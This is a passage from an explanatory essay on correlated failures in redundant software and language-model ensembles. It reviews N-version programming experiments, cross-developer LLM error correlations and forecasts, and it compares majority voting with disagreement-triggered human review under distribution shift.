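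Even when voting helps, it may help much less than it would if the programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on 2 in 10,000 inputs on average, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs in this example, compared with five if failures were independent.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for language models. They assume that models with accuracy $\alpha$ above one half share a hidden factor, so that any two have an underlying correlation $\rho$. Even with infinitely many models and the best way of combining their answers, the error rate can't fall below

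$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. In this model, the limit is the share of inputs that more than half of the models get wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, models that are 95% accurate have a limit of 1%, so adding models can remove up to 80% of the errors. If a shift lowers their accuracy to 60% and leaves the correlation unchanged, the limit rises to 36%, and adding models can remove at most 10% of the errors. Extra models can thus lose most of their value even if their errors do not become more correlated.

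### Designing systems to differ

Eckhardt and Lee treat all the systems as products of the same kind of development. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, one system of each kind fails jointly at the rate

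$$q_{AB} = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the two systems fail together less often than independent systems would.

Suppose A fails on 5% of one half of the inputs and 75% of the other half, and B has the reverse pattern. Each is wrong 40% of the time, but they fail together on only 3.75% of inputs, compared with 16% under independence. If B instead fails on 25% of the first half and 55% of the second, its error rate is still 40%, but its failures are concentrated in the same half as A's, and the joint failure rate rises to 21.25%. That is lower than the 28.25% for two A systems but higher than the 18.25% for two B systems. Because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, a mixed pair's joint failure rate can't exceed the average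 of the AA and BB rates, though it can exceed the lower of them.

Littlewood and colleagues add that a much less reliable B can make a mixed pair worse than two A systems, however different its mistakes are from A's. They also note that using several methods can be worse than using one when three systems decide by majority vote. They saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

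Even ResNet-50 and ALIGN, the most different pair of image classifiers, had positively correlated errors on ordinary images. Requiring different designs can also have drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separate programs for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between engineers that helps protect against mistakes in the requirements.

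### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, each of which used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor. After the programs passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

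Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. A preliminary analysis found that every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so working at separate locations did not prevent shared faults. Some of the mistakes were subtle. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the arithmetic has limited precision.

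Voting did help in the experiment, which is often cited against N-version programming. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a vote of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Results varied a lot, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They also cited a later NASA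 experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the one the critics preferred and also found that failures were not independent. But the programs in the original experiment were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that one application.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the tool often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of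 those pairs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs failed 173 tests on average, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting failed to correct the common mistake whenever at least two of the three programs made it. Neither experiment changed the kind of input between sets of tests, so neither shows how a shift affects joint failures.

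### Language models from different developers

Buying a second language model from another company is the most obvious way to get a different design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how different such models are by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

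These figures show how often a joint failure would go unnoticed if someone compared the two models' answers, not how often joint failures occur. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture matched 2 to 8 percentage points more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that accurate models get few easy questions wrong, so a larger share of their errors comes from questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

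The same problem arises when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. A stronger judge is therefore not a fully independent check on a weaker model.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured errors in forecasts. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. If $N$ forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

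$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters would. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and ten are worth about 1.3.

Some of this 0.77 correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have predicted, rather than from shared mistakes. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because they face the same outcomes.

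The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. When Spiro removed the questions on which all three models were confident and right, the remaining forecasts were clearly less accurate, but the correlation stayed almost the same, at 0.78. This doesn't test what happens when the data shift, because Spiro selected the questions by how well the models did on them.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 openly available models to estimate quantities such as physical sizes and totals, and measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. By the formula above, two different models are equivalent to 1.26 independent ones, nine to 1.57 and ten to 1.58, so the second model adds the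 equivalent of 0.26 independent models and the tenth adds about 0.01.

Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. This conflicts only mildly with Kim and colleagues, who found small effects of company and architecture among far more models. Different models clearly had less correlated errors than repeated answers from one model. Teams of thirty copies of one model reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than teams of copies of just one of them, but none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

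In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the difference to correlated errors, since the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Unequal skill must also matter, because every model had one vote even though their accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%, by nearly ten points, and only the best four models did better.

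At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is very weak evidence of what a better way of combining the models could achieve. Each question had four options, so 15 independent random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

None of these four studies compares the same models before and after a shift. The closest evidence is a small part of the Colombian test, where some questions depend on recent law. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and Manrique and colleagues suggest that the ruling came too late for the models' training data. If so, models from different companies can fail together because they all lack the same new information, though one question can't show how often this happens.

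Saxena and colleagues compared language models from different developers before and after a shift. Disagreement grew about as fast as error, but the models could still fail together in many cases.

### Voting or calling for human review

An operator can also use disagreement as a signal to stop, without knowing which output is right. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On a Swedish railway, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

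Critics of the 27-program experiment also argued that a set of programs gives a wrong result only if most of them make similar errors, because otherwise their disagreement shows that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed as well. Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends on whether the system can stop safely.

In the next table, human reviewers check every input on which the systems disagree, and the reviewers are always right. Each input has two possible answers, and difficulty follows the first two rows of the earlier table.

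| Rule | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Sent to people, before | Sent to people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three | 3.7% | 42.6% | – | – |
| Vote of nine | 2.9% | 47.6% | – | – |
| Review if two disagree | 1.7% | 28.25% | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Review if any of three disagree | 0.7% | 21.1% | 9.9% | 35.3% |
| Review unless all ten agree | 0.001% | 2.8% | 18.6% | 67.2% |

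After the shift, voting makes errors worse, while human review reduces them. But review takes people's time, and the number of cases they must handle rises by about 3.5 times, just when the systems are least reliable. If reviewers can't keep up, or start accepting answers without checking them, review loses much of its benefit.

The result for ten systems also depends on there being no inputs that every system is certain to get wrong. Suppose instead that after the shift every system fails on the same 25.4% of inputs, and each independently fails on 19.6% of the rest. Each system still has an error rate of 40%, and any two fail together on 28.25% of inputs and disagree on 23.5%, as in the table. A vote of three would help a little, lowering the error rate to 32.9%. But all ten would agree on a wrong answer 25.4% of the time instead of 2.8%, so an operator can't work out what a tenth system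 adds from pairwise disagreement alone.

Even reward models that were pretrained separately all gave higher scores to needless lists. This suggests that different systems can make the same error, so an operator also needs to check some of the answers on which every system agrees.

The Colombian test allows a rough comparison with real models. All 15 were right on 95 questions and wrong on five. Having people review every question on which the models disagreed would have left at most five wrong answers, compared with about 48 under majority voting, but people would have had to review about two-thirds of the questions. Reviewing the same number at random and using the best model's answers for the rest would have left about ten wrong answers. Using disagreement to choose which questions to review helped, but most of the improvement over voting came from the amount of human review.

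Voting can also waste useful differences between models. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles* (2025) reports that when several models wrote programs, choosing the most common solution often meant choosing a mistake that many of them shared. A selection method that took diversity into account achieved up to 95% of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have. It also worked with just two models.

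The evidence therefore favours using disagreement to trigger review, rather than letting a majority decide, when conditions may change and people can take over safely. Voting makes more sense when each system is rarely wrong, few inputs make most of them fail, and there is no time to stop. The anti-missile programs came close to meeting these conditions on familiar inputs. After a shift, the first two conditions can stop holding without any sign in the vote.

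Review works only if the systems answer separately. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own, three rounds reduced the spread by 93% but left the error the copies shared almost unchanged. An operator who compared only the final answers would have missed most of the disagreement that could warn of an error, and those answers would have been hardly more accurate.

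A second system should also do better than simply sending people the cases on which one model is unsure. In the image experiments, the members' own uncertainty was often at least as good a warning as their disagreement. The strongest reason to add a second system is to catch the first one's confident errors, which it can do only if it doesn't make the same errors. To check this, an operator needs correct answers for at least a sample of the new inputs, including some on which the two systems agree.
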